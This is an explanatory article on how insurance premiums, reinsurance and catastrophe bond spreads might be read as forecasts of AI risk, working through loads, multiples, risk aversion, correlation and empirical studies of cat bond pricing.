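# What insurance prices and risk-transfer markets can and cannot reveal about AI risk

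## What insurance and catastrophe bonds are, and why their prices might forecast AI risk

Insurance replaces the risk of a large loss with a small, certain payment. The buyer pays this premium for a set period, usually a year, and the insurer promises to pay for specified losses if they happen. Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance, from companies called reinsurers, so that one bad year does not ruin them. Since the late 1990s, insurers and reinsurers have also passed some of their largest risks to hedge funds, pension funds and other investors through catastrophe bonds, or cat bonds. Investors in a cat bond earn a high return but lose money if a defined disaster, typically a hurricane or earthquake, happens before the bond matures.

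The prices of these contracts depend at least partly on how likely the seller thinks the loss is, so some people look to insurers to judge the risk of artificial intelligence. When several large American insurers asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to leave AI out of their policies, Wilkins, in *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*, took the request as a warning, arguing that insurance companies are "about the closest thing we have to rational actors". Whether that inference holds depends on how the contracts work, which is easiest to see by following a single risk from its first owner to its last.

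### From a company to a bond investor

Suppose a company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little or no human supervision) handles refunds for online shops. The shops may sue if the agent promises refunds that nobody owes or leaks customers' data, so the company buys a liability policy, paying an insurer a premium of $100,000 at the start of the year. The policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $10 million. The policy also has exclusions, which are clauses that remove a named cause or kind of loss from coverage, such as fines. If no shop sues, the insurer keeps the premium and pays nothing. If a court awards one shop $3 million, the insurer pays it, possibly years after the agent's mistake. If the awards total $14 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the company must pay the other $4 million.

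Many companies have no policy like this one. Instead, they have an ordinary liability or cyber policy that does not mention AI and may cover AI losses for that reason. Insurers call this silent AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance market with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026.

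The invented insurer has sold a thousand of these policies, with limits that add up to $10 billion. It takes in $100 million a year and pays out about half of that in a normal year. It worries about a year in which a large share of its customers claim together because their products run on the same underlying model and the model has a fault. That is a reasonable worry, since three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The insurer therefore pays a reinsurer $20 million at the start of the year for a layer of cover. A layer is the band of losses between the point where a contract starts paying and the point where it stops. This one runs from $100 million to $300 million. If the year's claims reach $180 million, the insurer bears the first $100 million and the reinsurer reimburses the remaining $80 million. The insurer also bears any losses above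 $300 million.

The reinsurer keeps the lower half of the layer and uses a cat bond to transfer the risk on the upper half, from $200 million to $300 million. Artemis, a trade publication that tracks these bonds, describes how such a deal usually works. The reinsurer, now the bond's "sponsor", makes a contract with a special purpose vehicle, a company created only for this deal. When the vehicle issues the bond, investors pay it their principal, here $100 million, and it puts the money in a collateral account, typically in highly rated money market funds. Each year the sponsor pays the vehicle a premium, here $7.5 million, and the vehicle passes it to the investors together with the interest on the collateral.

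A cat bond's spread is the yearly return it pays above the return on its collateral. If the collateral earns 4% and the spread is 7.5 percentage points, investors receive 11.5%. Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) explains that the collateral's return floats with market rates, so holders bear very little interest rate risk. The spread therefore reflects what investors charge for taking on the disaster risk.

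When the term ends, the vehicle returns the principal to investors unless events have met the trigger, the condition that causes investors to lose principal. The term is three years in most cases, according to *Insurance Linked Securities*, an investor notice from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. Here the trigger is that the insurer's claims for a year pass $200 million. Each dollar of claims above that point moves a dollar from the collateral account to the reinsurer, until the $100 million is gone. The reinsurer doesn't have to rely on investors to pay later, because the cash has been in the account since the first day.

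Suppose modellers estimate a 2% chance each year that claims exceed $300 million, which would wipe the investors out, and a 1% chance that claims stop at $250 million, which would cost them half. The expected loss is the probability of each loss times its size, summed:

0.02 × $100 million + 0.01 × $50 million = $2.5 million a year, or 2.5% of principal.

Investors collect $7.5 million for bearing a risk with an expected loss of $2.5 million. The extra $5 million is the load, the part of a premium or spread above expected loss, which pays for expenses, capital, uncertainty and profit. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss, in this case 3.

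AI catastrophe bonds are still only a proposal, set out for instance in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Their closest existing equivalent is the cyber catastrophe bond, and sponsors had issued none in the standard format in 2026 by early September, according to Evans's *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026).

Many catastrophe bonds cover weather, and one of them shows how much can depend on the trigger. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) describes Mariah Re, a vehicle that raised $100 million in November 2010 to protect the insurer American Family Mutual against tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. Investors earned a spread of 6.25%, or $6.25 million a year. They would start to lose principal when estimated losses to the whole insurance industry passed $825 million, and would lose all of it at $925 million. The following April and May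 brought 983 tornadoes. By October 31, 2011, AIR Worldwide, the contract's modelling firm, had estimated industry losses at $836.6 million, so investors stood to lose $11.6 million. Four weeks later AIR reclassified a Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". Because its method gave metropolitan losses more weight, the estimate rose to $954.6 million. Investors lost the remaining $88.4 million, and the entire principal went to American Family.

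Mariah Re had an industry loss trigger. The hypothetical AI bond has an indemnity trigger, which depends on the actual losses of the sponsor or, in this case, the sponsor's client. A third common type, the parametric trigger, depends on a physical measurement such as wind speed or earthquake magnitude. Indemnity triggers track losses most closely, but they pay an average of two to three years after the event, compared with about three months for the other two types, according to the Chicago Fed.

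### Three sizes of AI harm

The smallest AI losses are everyday claims, such as when an agent gives bad financial advice, deletes a customer's code, infringes a copyright or defames somebody. One of the larger ones came from Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) recounts how the AI-generated text above Google's search results falsely stated that its state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River estimated that it lost $24 million in sales in 2024 and sued Google for $110 million. These claims are called everyday because of their size, but the harm can be grave. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after a series of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Econofact lists such suits among the costs that AI companies hope to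 cover with insurance and venture funding.

Insurers call a rare event a catastrophe if it costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues judge that private insurers could bear AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions, with some strain. An AI catastrophe can consist entirely of everyday claims that happen to arrive together, as in the $300 million year in the example above.

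The third and largest category is what Trout and colleagues call societal-scale risks, those above roughly $50 billion, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a bioterrorist attack with mass casualties. Many people in AI policy mean only this category by "catastrophic risk", which causes a good deal of confusion when they talk to insurers. The threshold is loose, since insurers paid $62 billion for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, by the Chicago Fed's figures, though this depleted reinsurers' capital and made their prices jump. Whether private insurers can cover a loss depends on both its size and how many policies it hits at once.

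The constraint is capacity, the total cover that insurers are willing to sell for a risk. Capacity depends on capital, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers have to hold more capital against more volatile losses. *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reports the broker Aon's estimate that reinsurance capital has reached a record $800 billion worldwide, including $144.5 billion from outside investors. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* put cat bonds outstanding at $67.6 billion in late November 2026. But the same capital already backs cover for hurricanes, earthquakes, fires and lawsuits around the world. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion, more than twelve times the $800 billion. For losses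 that large, the government is the insurer of last resort, even if it never agreed to cover them.

### Why a price might be a forecast

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, while a person who gives a probability in a survey loses nothing by being wrong. If an insurer charges $100,000 for policies that cost it $150,000 on average, it loses an average of $50,000 on each and soon notices. Insurers also employ underwriters to assess and price each risk and actuaries to estimate losses statistically, and they hire outside firms to model disasters. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes using these skills even where nobody plans to sell a policy. Analysts would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and underwriting analysis would provide estimates of their likelihood and dollar damages. Most insurance and reinsurance contracts last a year, so insurers and reinsurers have to set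 prices again at least that often, using whatever they have learned in between.

The best evidence that prices can forecast comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a contract listed on an offshore exchange in the summer of 2003, which paid $100 if John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official, lost his post by the end of August. It first traded at around $40. On July 31 the price rose to about $80 within minutes of the first reports that he would resign, hours before the news was widely known. It fell back towards $50 during August, then closed at $96 on the day he submitted his resignation letter. Prediction markets also have a good broader record. In the last week before four American presidential elections, the Iowa Electronic Markets missed the two parties' vote shares by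 about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll.

It is unclear how much of this applies to insurance and cat bonds. The Iowa market capped each trader's position at $500, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz mostly set aside markets large enough for investors to share serious risks, which is the purpose of insurance and cat bonds. Elections also happen on schedule and show whose forecast was right. With AI, the experts may know too little. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. They also doubt that AI cat bonds would reveal much by themselves, because the product is complicated and AI companies know far more about their systems than any investor does. *When Does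 Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concedes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the industry, but reasonably argues that a crude estimate of future catastrophic costs may still be better than what AI companies would otherwise act on, since they have reasons to understate those costs.

### What a useful signal needs

A price can forecast a risk only to the extent that beliefs about that risk set the price. This rules out "silent AI" cover, where an ordinary liability policy covers AI losses without mentioning them. The premium on such a policy reflects accidents like falls on wet floors and from faulty ladders, and it would be the same if the underwriter had never heard of AI. The price of explicit AI cover is more informative, but it also depends on how much capital is available to back insurance.

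The payout also has to match the harm that the forecaster cares about. The hypothetical insurer pays at most $10 million per customer, so when it prices one policy, it has no reason to consider whether the worst case is a $20 million loss or a $20 billion one. Exclusions create a similar gap because the insurer doesn't pay for the harms they cover. A bond's trigger can also fail to match the actual damage, as happened to Mariah Re's investors with one storm in Kansas.

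Forecasting from prices also requires a known relation between price and probability. Even for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, Wolfers and Zitzewitz note, the price equals the probability only if traders are indifferent to risk. The two differ when the event tends to happen while investors are losing money elsewhere. An AI disaster would probably coincide with such losses because it would lower the share prices of AI companies, a difficulty that AI Frontiers acknowledges. Investors would want a higher return for taking that risk, but outsiders see only the total spread, not how much of it covers expected loss. The 7.5% spread in the example fits an expected loss of 2.5% if the spread is 3 times the expected loss, and 1.5% if it is 5 times.

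Some signals, such as a refusal to sell cover, are not prices. Both kinds of signal can be judged by their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if the risk is high than if it is low. A signal with a ratio near one carries almost no information. For example, some insurers want to exclude AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would do so with 90% probability if AI losses were going to be severe, and with 80% probability if the losses were going to be mild but hard to estimate. The ratio would then be only about 1.1. The 80% figure is plausible because even a harmless system can be hard for insurers to understand. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic, which declines to cover large language models, called the technology "too much of a black box" (quoted in Wilkins).

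The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. A forecaster who had put the chance of severe losses at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by the ratio and get a new estimate of 22%. If insurers excluded mild risks only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9, and the same news would raise the estimate from 20% to 69%.

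## How to work back from a price to a probability

To turn a price into a probability, a forecaster first removes the load to find the expected loss, then splits the expected loss into how often a loss happens and how large it is. Both steps require information beyond the price.

For an insurance policy, the relation is:

premium = expected loss + load

The invented insurer charges the maker of the refund agent $100,000 a year and pays out about half its premiums in a normal year, so the expected loss on the policy is roughly $50,000. That figure fits very different risks. It would be the same if one customer in 200 claimed the full $10 million limit each year, or if one in ten made a claim and the average claim was $500,000.

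For a cat bond, there are two relations:

spread = multiple × expected loss

expected loss = trigger probability × share of principal lost

The share of principal lost is an average over the cases that meet the trigger. The invented bond has a 3% chance each year of meeting its trigger. When it does, investors lose 83% of their principal on average, so the expected loss is 2.5% a year.

Two bonds can have the same expected loss but quite different trigger probabilities. *Pricing Risk Transfer Transactions* (Lane, 2000) collects the figures that sponsors gave investors in 1999. Mosaic 2A, a bond for the insurer USF&G, and Concentric Re, a bond for Oriental Land, the company that owns Tokyo Disneyland, both had an expected loss of 0.42% a year. Investors in Mosaic 2A had a 1.15% yearly chance of losing money and would lose an average of 37% of their principal if they did. For Concentric Re,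 the chance was 0.64% and the average loss 66%. The spreads also differed, at 4.08% and 3.14%, but nobody could have worked out the trigger probabilities from them.

### What the load pays for

Part of the load covers expenses, such as salaries, brokers' commissions and claims handling, and part is profit. Neither has much to do with AI. The other two parts, capital and uncertainty, are harder to estimate and usually matter more for rare disasters.

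Insurers hold capital so that they can pay claims in a bad year, and the owners of that capital want a return on it even in years without claims. A reinsurer can spread this cost by backing many contracts with the same capital, since hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan rarely happen at the same time. Cat bond investors can't do this within a single bond, because they put up a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues give this as the reason cat bonds would be an expensive way to cover AI catastrophes.

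Uncertainty means doubt about the expected loss itself. The reinsurer Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* illustrates this with two urns, an example borrowed from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 20 marbles, of which one is amber, so a ticket that pays $100 for drawing the amber marble is worth $5. The other urn also holds 20 marbles, but nobody knows how many are amber. Gen Re compares much of the extreme AI and cyber risk to the second urn. A seller who must price a ticket for that urn will probably assume more amber marbles than its best guess. Similarly, if one modeller puts the chance of a loss at 1% and another at 5%, an insurer may charge as if it were 5% without having concluded that the second modeller is right.

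Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, tried to measure these parts using bonds issued between 1998 and 2008. They rejected the idea of a constant multiple, since multiples are high on safe bonds and low on risky ones. (In Lane's 1999 data, the multiple was about 25 on the safest bond and 2.5 on the riskiest.) A straight line fitted much better. For bonds covering windstorms in the United States, it was:

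spread = 3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss

A hurricane bond with the same 2.5% expected loss as the invented AI bond would need a spread of 9.3%. Bodoff and Gan conjecture that the constant is the return investors want on their capital, because it was higher for the risks that already dominate investors' portfolios: 3.33% for American wind and 3.78% for Californian earthquakes, against 1.61% for European wind and 2.28% for Japanese earthquakes. They think the multiplier exceeds 1 because investors don't fully trust the modellers' estimates. It was about 2.4 or 2.5 for American and European wind, and lower for earthquakes. On this reading, the 9.3% consists of 2.5 points for expected loss, 3.3 for capital and 3.5 for doubt about the estimate. The last part would presumably be larger for AI, where modellers have far less evidence than they do for wind.

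### What a 12% spread could mean

The clearest published price for an AI cat bond comes from the proposal in AI Frontiers. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, and calculates the developer's annual payment as the expected loss plus the multiple times the expected loss:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The proposal calls this payment a coupon, but it is a spread, because investors receive it on top of the return on the collateral. (Elsewhere "coupon" often means the total, and a forecaster has to subtract the collateral's return to get the spread.) Because the formula adds the expected loss once more, the multiple in the usual sense, which is the spread divided by the expected loss, is 5 to 7. The proposal bases its range on historical multiples of roughly 2 to 5 from Artemis. If those already follow the usual convention, the formula counts the expected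 loss twice.

Suppose such a bond came to market with a spread of 12%, the middle of the range, and an outsider knew the spread but not the 2%. The outsider could divide the spread by the multiple to get the expected loss, then divide that by the share of principal lost to get the trigger probability.

| Assumed multiple | Expected loss per year | Trigger probability if investors lose everything | Trigger probability if they lose half |
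|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The same price fits yearly probabilities from about 1.7% to 12%. Over a three-year bond, if the risk stayed constant, that would be a 5% to 32% chance that the trigger is met at least once. None of the assumptions in the table is extreme. Lane and Mahul's *Catastrophe Risk Pricing* estimated the long-run average multiple for natural catastrophes at 2.69, and the multiple for a new and poorly understood risk could easily be twice that. The bond's documents would normally give the share of principal lost and the modeller's estimate of the expected loss, but a forecaster who relies on that estimate is no longer inferring the probability from the price.

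The straight-line formula narrows the range, but only by using a constant and multiplier from other disasters. A 12% spread gives an expected loss of 3.6% with the figures for American wind and 5.6% with those for Californian earthquakes. *Cyber bonds and their pricing models* (2019) also uses figures from earthquake bonds, a constant of 3.35% and a multiplier of about 1.48, to price a hypothetical cyber bond. With those, the same spread would give an expected loss of 5.8%. There's no particular reason why investors should want the same return for AI risk as for earthquakes.

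The 12% is also not a market price. It is based on a 2% estimate that the proposal does not derive, so dividing 12% by 6 only recovers that assumption. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), AI cat bonds have not appeared because the market has no accepted trigger for them. A trigger based on an outage at an AI provider, for example, may bear little relation to the losses insurers pay.

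### Losses that come at a bad time

Even if expenses, profit and doubt added nothing to the spread, it could still differ from the probability of the disaster, because investors care about when they lose money as well as how often. A dollar matters more to people who have just become poorer, so investors will pay extra for an asset that holds its value in a crisis and demand a higher return on one that loses value then.

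Let p be the probability of a disaster that wipes out a bond, and let k be how much more a dollar is worth to investors after the disaster than without it. Investors will then price the bond as if the probability were:

market-implied probability = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If k is 1, the two probabilities are the same. Suppose instead that p is 2% and that investors have to cut their consumption by a quarter after an AI disaster. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion (power utility with a coefficient of 4), a dollar after the disaster is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as usual, and the market-implied probability is 6.1%. A forecaster who treated 6.1% as the actual probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of about three, even though nobody in the market had made a mistake.

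In *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, Hull, Predescu and White found that the price of a seven-year corporate bond rated A implies a probability of default almost ten times the historical rate. Some of the difference arises because companies default in clusters during recessions, when investors are also losing money on their other investments. Investors may also expect more defaults in the future than in the past, and that part of the difference would be a real forecast.

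Hurricanes and earthquakes rarely move share prices much, so k should be near 1 for most existing cat bonds. Yet these bonds pay more than corporate bonds with the same rating. Dieckmann (2011) argues in *A Consumption-Based Evaluation of the Cat Bond Market* that investors' preferences about consumption can explain this.

An AI disaster could push k well above 1 by dragging down AI shares, which ordinary pension portfolios now hold a lot of. How much this adds to the spread depends on the trigger. If thousands of refund agents went wrong on the same day and insurers' claims reached $200 million, most investors would barely notice, and k would stay close to 1. If an attack shut down a power grid, k would be much higher. The load for correlation is therefore largest on the bonds that would interest a forecaster of extreme risk.

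AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by holding the bond and betting against technology shares. That works if the shares fall when the bond loses money. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a case in which they would rise. In its model, a sudden leap in AI productivity raises total consumption by 50%, but most of the gain goes to the owners of private AI companies, and the typical household's consumption falls by 25%. Publicly traded AI shares also gain, so households buy them as partial insurance. If households think the chance of such a leap is 1% a year, AI shares trade at roughly twice the price of other shares per dollar of dividends. An investor who held a bond triggered by this kind of upheaval and had bet against technology shares would lose on both.

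AI agents wrote all of Chen's paper except the preface, where Chen lists the paper's flaws, including minor mathematical errors and a proposition that is wrong as stated. That proposition is about whether households would want to block AI development, and the result about share prices does not depend on it. The model is useful here because it shows that "AI disaster" covers events with opposite effects on AI shares, so a forecaster can't work out the correction for correlation without deciding which disaster the bond covers.

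Investors may also fail to charge for a risk's correlation with the wider economy. *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) examines securities that banks built by pooling corporate credit risk and dividing it into slices. The safest slices lost money only in a severe recession, so they should have paid much more than ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating, but from 2004 to 2007 they paid about the same. The paper estimates that buyers of the AAA-rated slices could have earned a spread four to five times larger by taking comparable risks in stock index options. The buyers had relied on credit ratings, which reflect how likely a default is but not the state of the economy when it happens. Buyers of an AI bond who relied on a modeller's expected loss could make the same error. A forecaster who then adjusted the price to remove a correlation load that it did not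 contain would underestimate the risk.

### More danger or more doubt

An AI bond's spread can rise because investors think AI has become riskier, or only because they have become less sure how risky it is. Advocates of "AI risk bonds" have a simple model that makes this difference precise.

An investor has one dollar and two choices. A safe asset returns r dollars after a year. The bond returns R dollars, unless the trigger is met, in which case it returns nothing. The trigger depends on the AI system's impact, a single number that is positive if the system does good and negative if it does harm. The investor loses everything if the impact is at or below a threshold τ. Nobody knows the true distribution of the impact, so what counts is the investor's belief. In the model this is a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with mean μ and width s. The perceived probability of the trigger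 is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

The investor is risk-averse, with utility 1 − e^(−aw) from having w dollars, where a higher a means more aversion to risk. If the safe asset were the better deal, nobody would buy the bond, and if the bond were better, buyers would bid up its price until its return fell. In equilibrium the two are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Solving for the bond's return gives:

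R = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (e^(−ar) − p)]

For example, if the threshold is −100, the mean is 0, the width is 25 and the safe asset returns 4%, the investor thinks the trigger has a 1.8% chance of being met. With a equal to 1, the bond has to pay a spread of 3.4%. If the investor comes to believe that the AI system is more harmful on average, so that the mean falls to −25, the perceived chance rises to 4.7% and the spread to 9.5%. Both rise by the same amount if the mean stays at 0 and the width grows by a third, because only the ratio (μ − τ)/s affects the price. An outsider therefore can't tell from the price whether the mean or the width changed.

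If an investor's doubt justifies a wider range of outcomes, the chance of a catastrophe really is higher given what the investor knows, and a forecaster with the same information should agree. But that doubt can come from secrecy. In the model, a developer that let outsiders inspect its system could lower its yield without making the system any safer on average, and a forecaster who saw the yield fall might think that the system had improved.

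The investor's attitude to risk has a similar effect. If a rises from 1 to 2 and beliefs stay as they were at the start, the spread doubles from 3.4% to 6.9%. If p, the perceived chance of the trigger, is above e^(−ar), no return is high enough to attract the investor. This threshold is 35% when a is 1 and 12.5% when a is 2. AI Frontiers argues that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest a higher risk than developers or regulators assume, but in this model it could equally suggest cautious buyers.

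The model's investor puts the whole dollar into one asset, so the model leaves out the correlation with other investments described above, which would be another reason for a high yield. It still shows that a worse expected outcome, more doubt, and more caution can each raise the price, and that one price isn't enough to separate them.

### Inferring cyber losses from filed prices

Insurance buyers can usually choose among several limits, and the price of each extra layer of cover is evidence of how likely losses of that size are. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) uses this to infer a whole distribution of losses from cyber insurance prices.

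Insurers in most American markets must file their pricing rules with state regulators, who make them public. Woods and colleagues searched California's filings, found 131 on cyber insurance and kept the 26 whose pricing schedules let them calculate detailed prices. Each schedule starts with a base rate that depends on the customer's revenue and multiplies it by factors for the limit, the industry and the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the customer pays). In one schedule, the base rate for a retailer with revenue of $50 million is $5,225. A $25,000 deductible multiplies this by 0.95, so a policy with a $1 million limit costs $4,964. They repeated this for every combination of limit and deductible in all 26 schedules and got 6,828 prices for the same imaginary retailer.

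Under that schedule's factors, with the smallest listed deductible, $1 million of cover costs $5,225, $2 million costs $5,915 and $3 million costs $6,505. The second million therefore costs $690 and the third costs $590. Suppose the load is zero, so each price equals the expected payout. A loss above $2 million would use up the second million, so if such losses had more than a 0.069% chance a year, the second million would cost more than $690. If their chance were less than 0.059%, the third million would cost less than $590. Ignoring the small deductible, these prices imply that the yearly chance of a loss above $2 million is between 0.059% and 0.069%. If half of every price were load, both figures would be half as large.

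Woods and colleagues did this by computer for all the prices at once. They chose a family of probability distributions, guessed its parameters, calculated the expected payout for each limit and deductible, compared the results with the filed prices, and adjusted the guess until the match stopped improving. They tried six families on each schedule. The gamma distribution was the best fit for 16 of the 26, with an average error of 22% across all the schedules. They then averaged the best distribution from each schedule, much as Francis Galton averaged a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight at a county fair, hence the name "County Fair".

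The average gave the retailer a 2.3% chance each year of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000. The 2.3% figure is plausible, and it is useful because public data on cyber losses mostly come from much larger companies. The $428,000 figure is not very believable. The 26 base premiums, usually for $1 million of cover, averaged $7,211, which should be about what insurers expected to pay, assuming no load. Nearly all of the $428,000 therefore comes from losses far above the limits on sale, and over half comes from losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, at least twenty times the retailer's annual revenue.

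A single schedule, number 11, produced 99.2% of the probability-weighted losses above $100 million and more than doubled the expected loss. Only one insurer offered a limit above $50 million. An insurer's prices contain no information about the size of losses above its limit, so the shape of the curve there comes from the choice of distribution. A forecaster who tried the same method on AI policies would learn more about ordinary losses than about catastrophes.

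The method has other weaknesses. Woods and colleagues set the load to zero, which overstates losses by whatever insurers spend or keep, though anyone with an estimate of the load can scale the results down. Underwriters can also adjust a quote from the filed price, often by up to 25% either way. Insurers may deliberately underprice a new kind of cover to collect claims data or to balance their exposure to natural disasters. They may also make the same errors, because they share sources and talk to each other, and averaging 26 schedules removes only independent errors. The University of Innsbruck's *Quantifying Cyber Risk* project set out to test how reliable such inferences are, using artificial loss distributions and real data on cybercrime.

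### Comparing prices

A forecaster who can't trust the level of a price may still learn from comparing two prices. Suppose two AI developers issued bonds in the same week with the same term and trigger, and one paid a spread of 8% while the other paid 12%. If investors applied the same multiple to both, the second bond would have 1.5 times the expected loss of the first, whatever the multiple was. With a straight-line formula, the constant drops out when the forecaster subtracts one spread from the other. The four-point gap then implies a difference in expected loss of 1.6 to 2.7 points a year, using the lowest and highest multipliers that Bodoff and Gan found for wind and earthquakes.

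In the cyber filings, for example, some insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest, which suggests that they expected losses to be up to 100 times as large. Cover for fraudulent wire transfers consistently cost 5% to 15% as much as cyber liability cover. Expenses and profit may distort these ratios, but they are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. The main weakness of these comparisons is that they assume the load is the same on both sides. Of two equally dangerous AI developers, the more secretive one would probably pay more, for the reasons in the model above.

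Price changes over time need more care, since the load changes too. According to *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, cat bond premiums moved with the credit spreads of corporate bonds between 2002 and 2012, and more closely during the financial crisis. After Hurricane Katrina, premiums for hurricane risk rose mainly because investors charged a higher multiple of the modelled expected loss. Either effect would mislead somebody who watched a single price.

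One way to separate a change in risk from a change in available capital is to subtract the change in a bond that shares the same investors but not the same risk. If the spread on an AI bond rose from 12% to 18% over a month in which hurricane bonds rose from 8% to 9%, most of the increase would be specific to AI. Timing also helps, because the amount of capital in the market has no time to change when a spread jumps within hours of a news report, as the price of the Poindexter contract did. A forecaster needs resale prices for this, because a cat bond's spread at issue is a single observation and most insurance policies change price only once a year. Bodoff and Gan left resale prices out of their study because they thought the prices were not reliable enough when so many investors held their bonds to maturity.

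Even a price jump clearly caused by a news report has two possible explanations. If the multiple stays at 5, a rise in price from 12% to 18% means the expected loss has risen from 2.4% to 3.6%. If the expected loss is unchanged, the multiple has risen from 5 to 7.5, and the news has made investors less certain about AI but not more pessimistic. A serious AI incident would probably raise both the expected loss and the multiple.

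## How well catastrophe bond prices have matched risk

Cat bonds allow a better test of insurance prices than almost any other contract. Investors receive an estimate of the expected loss before they buy, and a few years later the bond has either lost money or repaid its principal. This record helps show whether riskier bonds pay more, whether bonds lose money about as often as modellers predict, and whether prices contain useful information missing from the modellers' estimates. These questions need separate answers, since investors could price every bond in strict proportion to a modelled loss that was ten times too low.

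### Spreads and modelled losses

Lane and Mahul compared spreads with modelled expected losses for 247 tranches sold between 1997 and early 2008. (A tranche is a slice of a deal with its own risk and its own price.) The straight line that fitted best was:

spread = 3.20% + 2.09 × expected loss

Expected loss alone accounted for about 71% of the differences in spread between tranches, and it was also the most important factor in later studies with more bonds. Braun (2012), *Determinants of the cat bond spread at issuance*, ran regressions on 356 of 402 tranches from June 1997 to August 2011, leaving out incomplete records and outliers. Apart from expected loss, spreads depended on the territory, the sponsor, the general price of reinsurance and the spread on corporate bonds with a similar credit rating. The size of the issue, its term, its trigger and the type of disaster made no clear difference.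 Braun (2016), *Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds*, extended the data to the end of 2012 and built a formula that predicted the spreads of bonds outside the sample better than several earlier formulas. A similarly titled master's thesis, *Pricing in the Primary Market for CAT bonds*, covers 1,087 tranches up to March 2020 and has much the same results.

Riskier catastrophe bonds pay more, but spreads reliably rank bonds by risk only when the bonds cover similar disasters at about the same time. Lane and Mahul's estimates for 2003 to early 2008 imply that a bond with a 2% expected loss would pay a spread of 8.9% in an average market if it covered American wind, but only 6.0% if it covered European wind. An outsider who saw only the two spreads would think the American bond was about 50% riskier.

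The date of sale matters at least as much. On two occasions, the reinsurer Swiss Re sold a bond and then sold the same risk again a year or two later. These sales show how much the price can change when the modelled loss stays the same. The table compares them with three market-wide averages. The figures come from Lane and Mahul, except in the last row, which uses weekly data from *Do CAT Bond Yields Predict Future Catastrophic Events?*, a study of the American market.

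| Date | Bonds | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | Swiss Re's Arbor I | 4.86% | 15.25% | 3.1 |
| June 2005 | Arbor I, sold again | 4.86% | 12.00% | 2.5 |
| June 2006 | Swiss Re's Successor IIA | 5.04% | 17.50% | 3.5 |
| June 2007 | Successor IIA, sold again | 5.04% | 14.00% | 2.8 |
| Mid-2006 | 41 bonds at resale prices | | | 3.3 |
| March 2008 | 83 bonds at resale prices | | | 1.7 |
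| October 2010 to December 2024 | Whole market, average | 1.92% | 5.83% | 3.0 |

The multiple for the whole market halved in less than two years, but it was steadier over a longer period. Braun found a clear downward trend from 1997 to 2011, which fits the very high returns on the first bonds. Dieckmann, in *By force of nature*, estimates spreads at two to three times expected loss after allowing for differences between bonds. A forecaster who applied a multiple of 3 to every bond would therefore have been about right on average but wrong by almost a factor of two in March 2008.

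Etzion, Kypraios and Forgues (2019), in *Employing Finance in Pursuit of the Sustainable Development Goals*, studied every cat bond issued up to March 2016 and concluded that the chance of a loss is not the main thing that determines the yield. This seems to contradict the findings above, mostly because the studies compared different things. Etzion and colleagues compared yearly averages. The average expected loss hardly changed in two decades, so it could not explain why the average spread jumped after Hurricane Katrina and again in the financial crisis. Braun, like Lane and Mahul, compared bonds with each other, and expected loss varies a great deal between bonds. Someone who watched the spread of a single AI bond over several years would also be comparing across time, where the spread is a weaker guide to risk.

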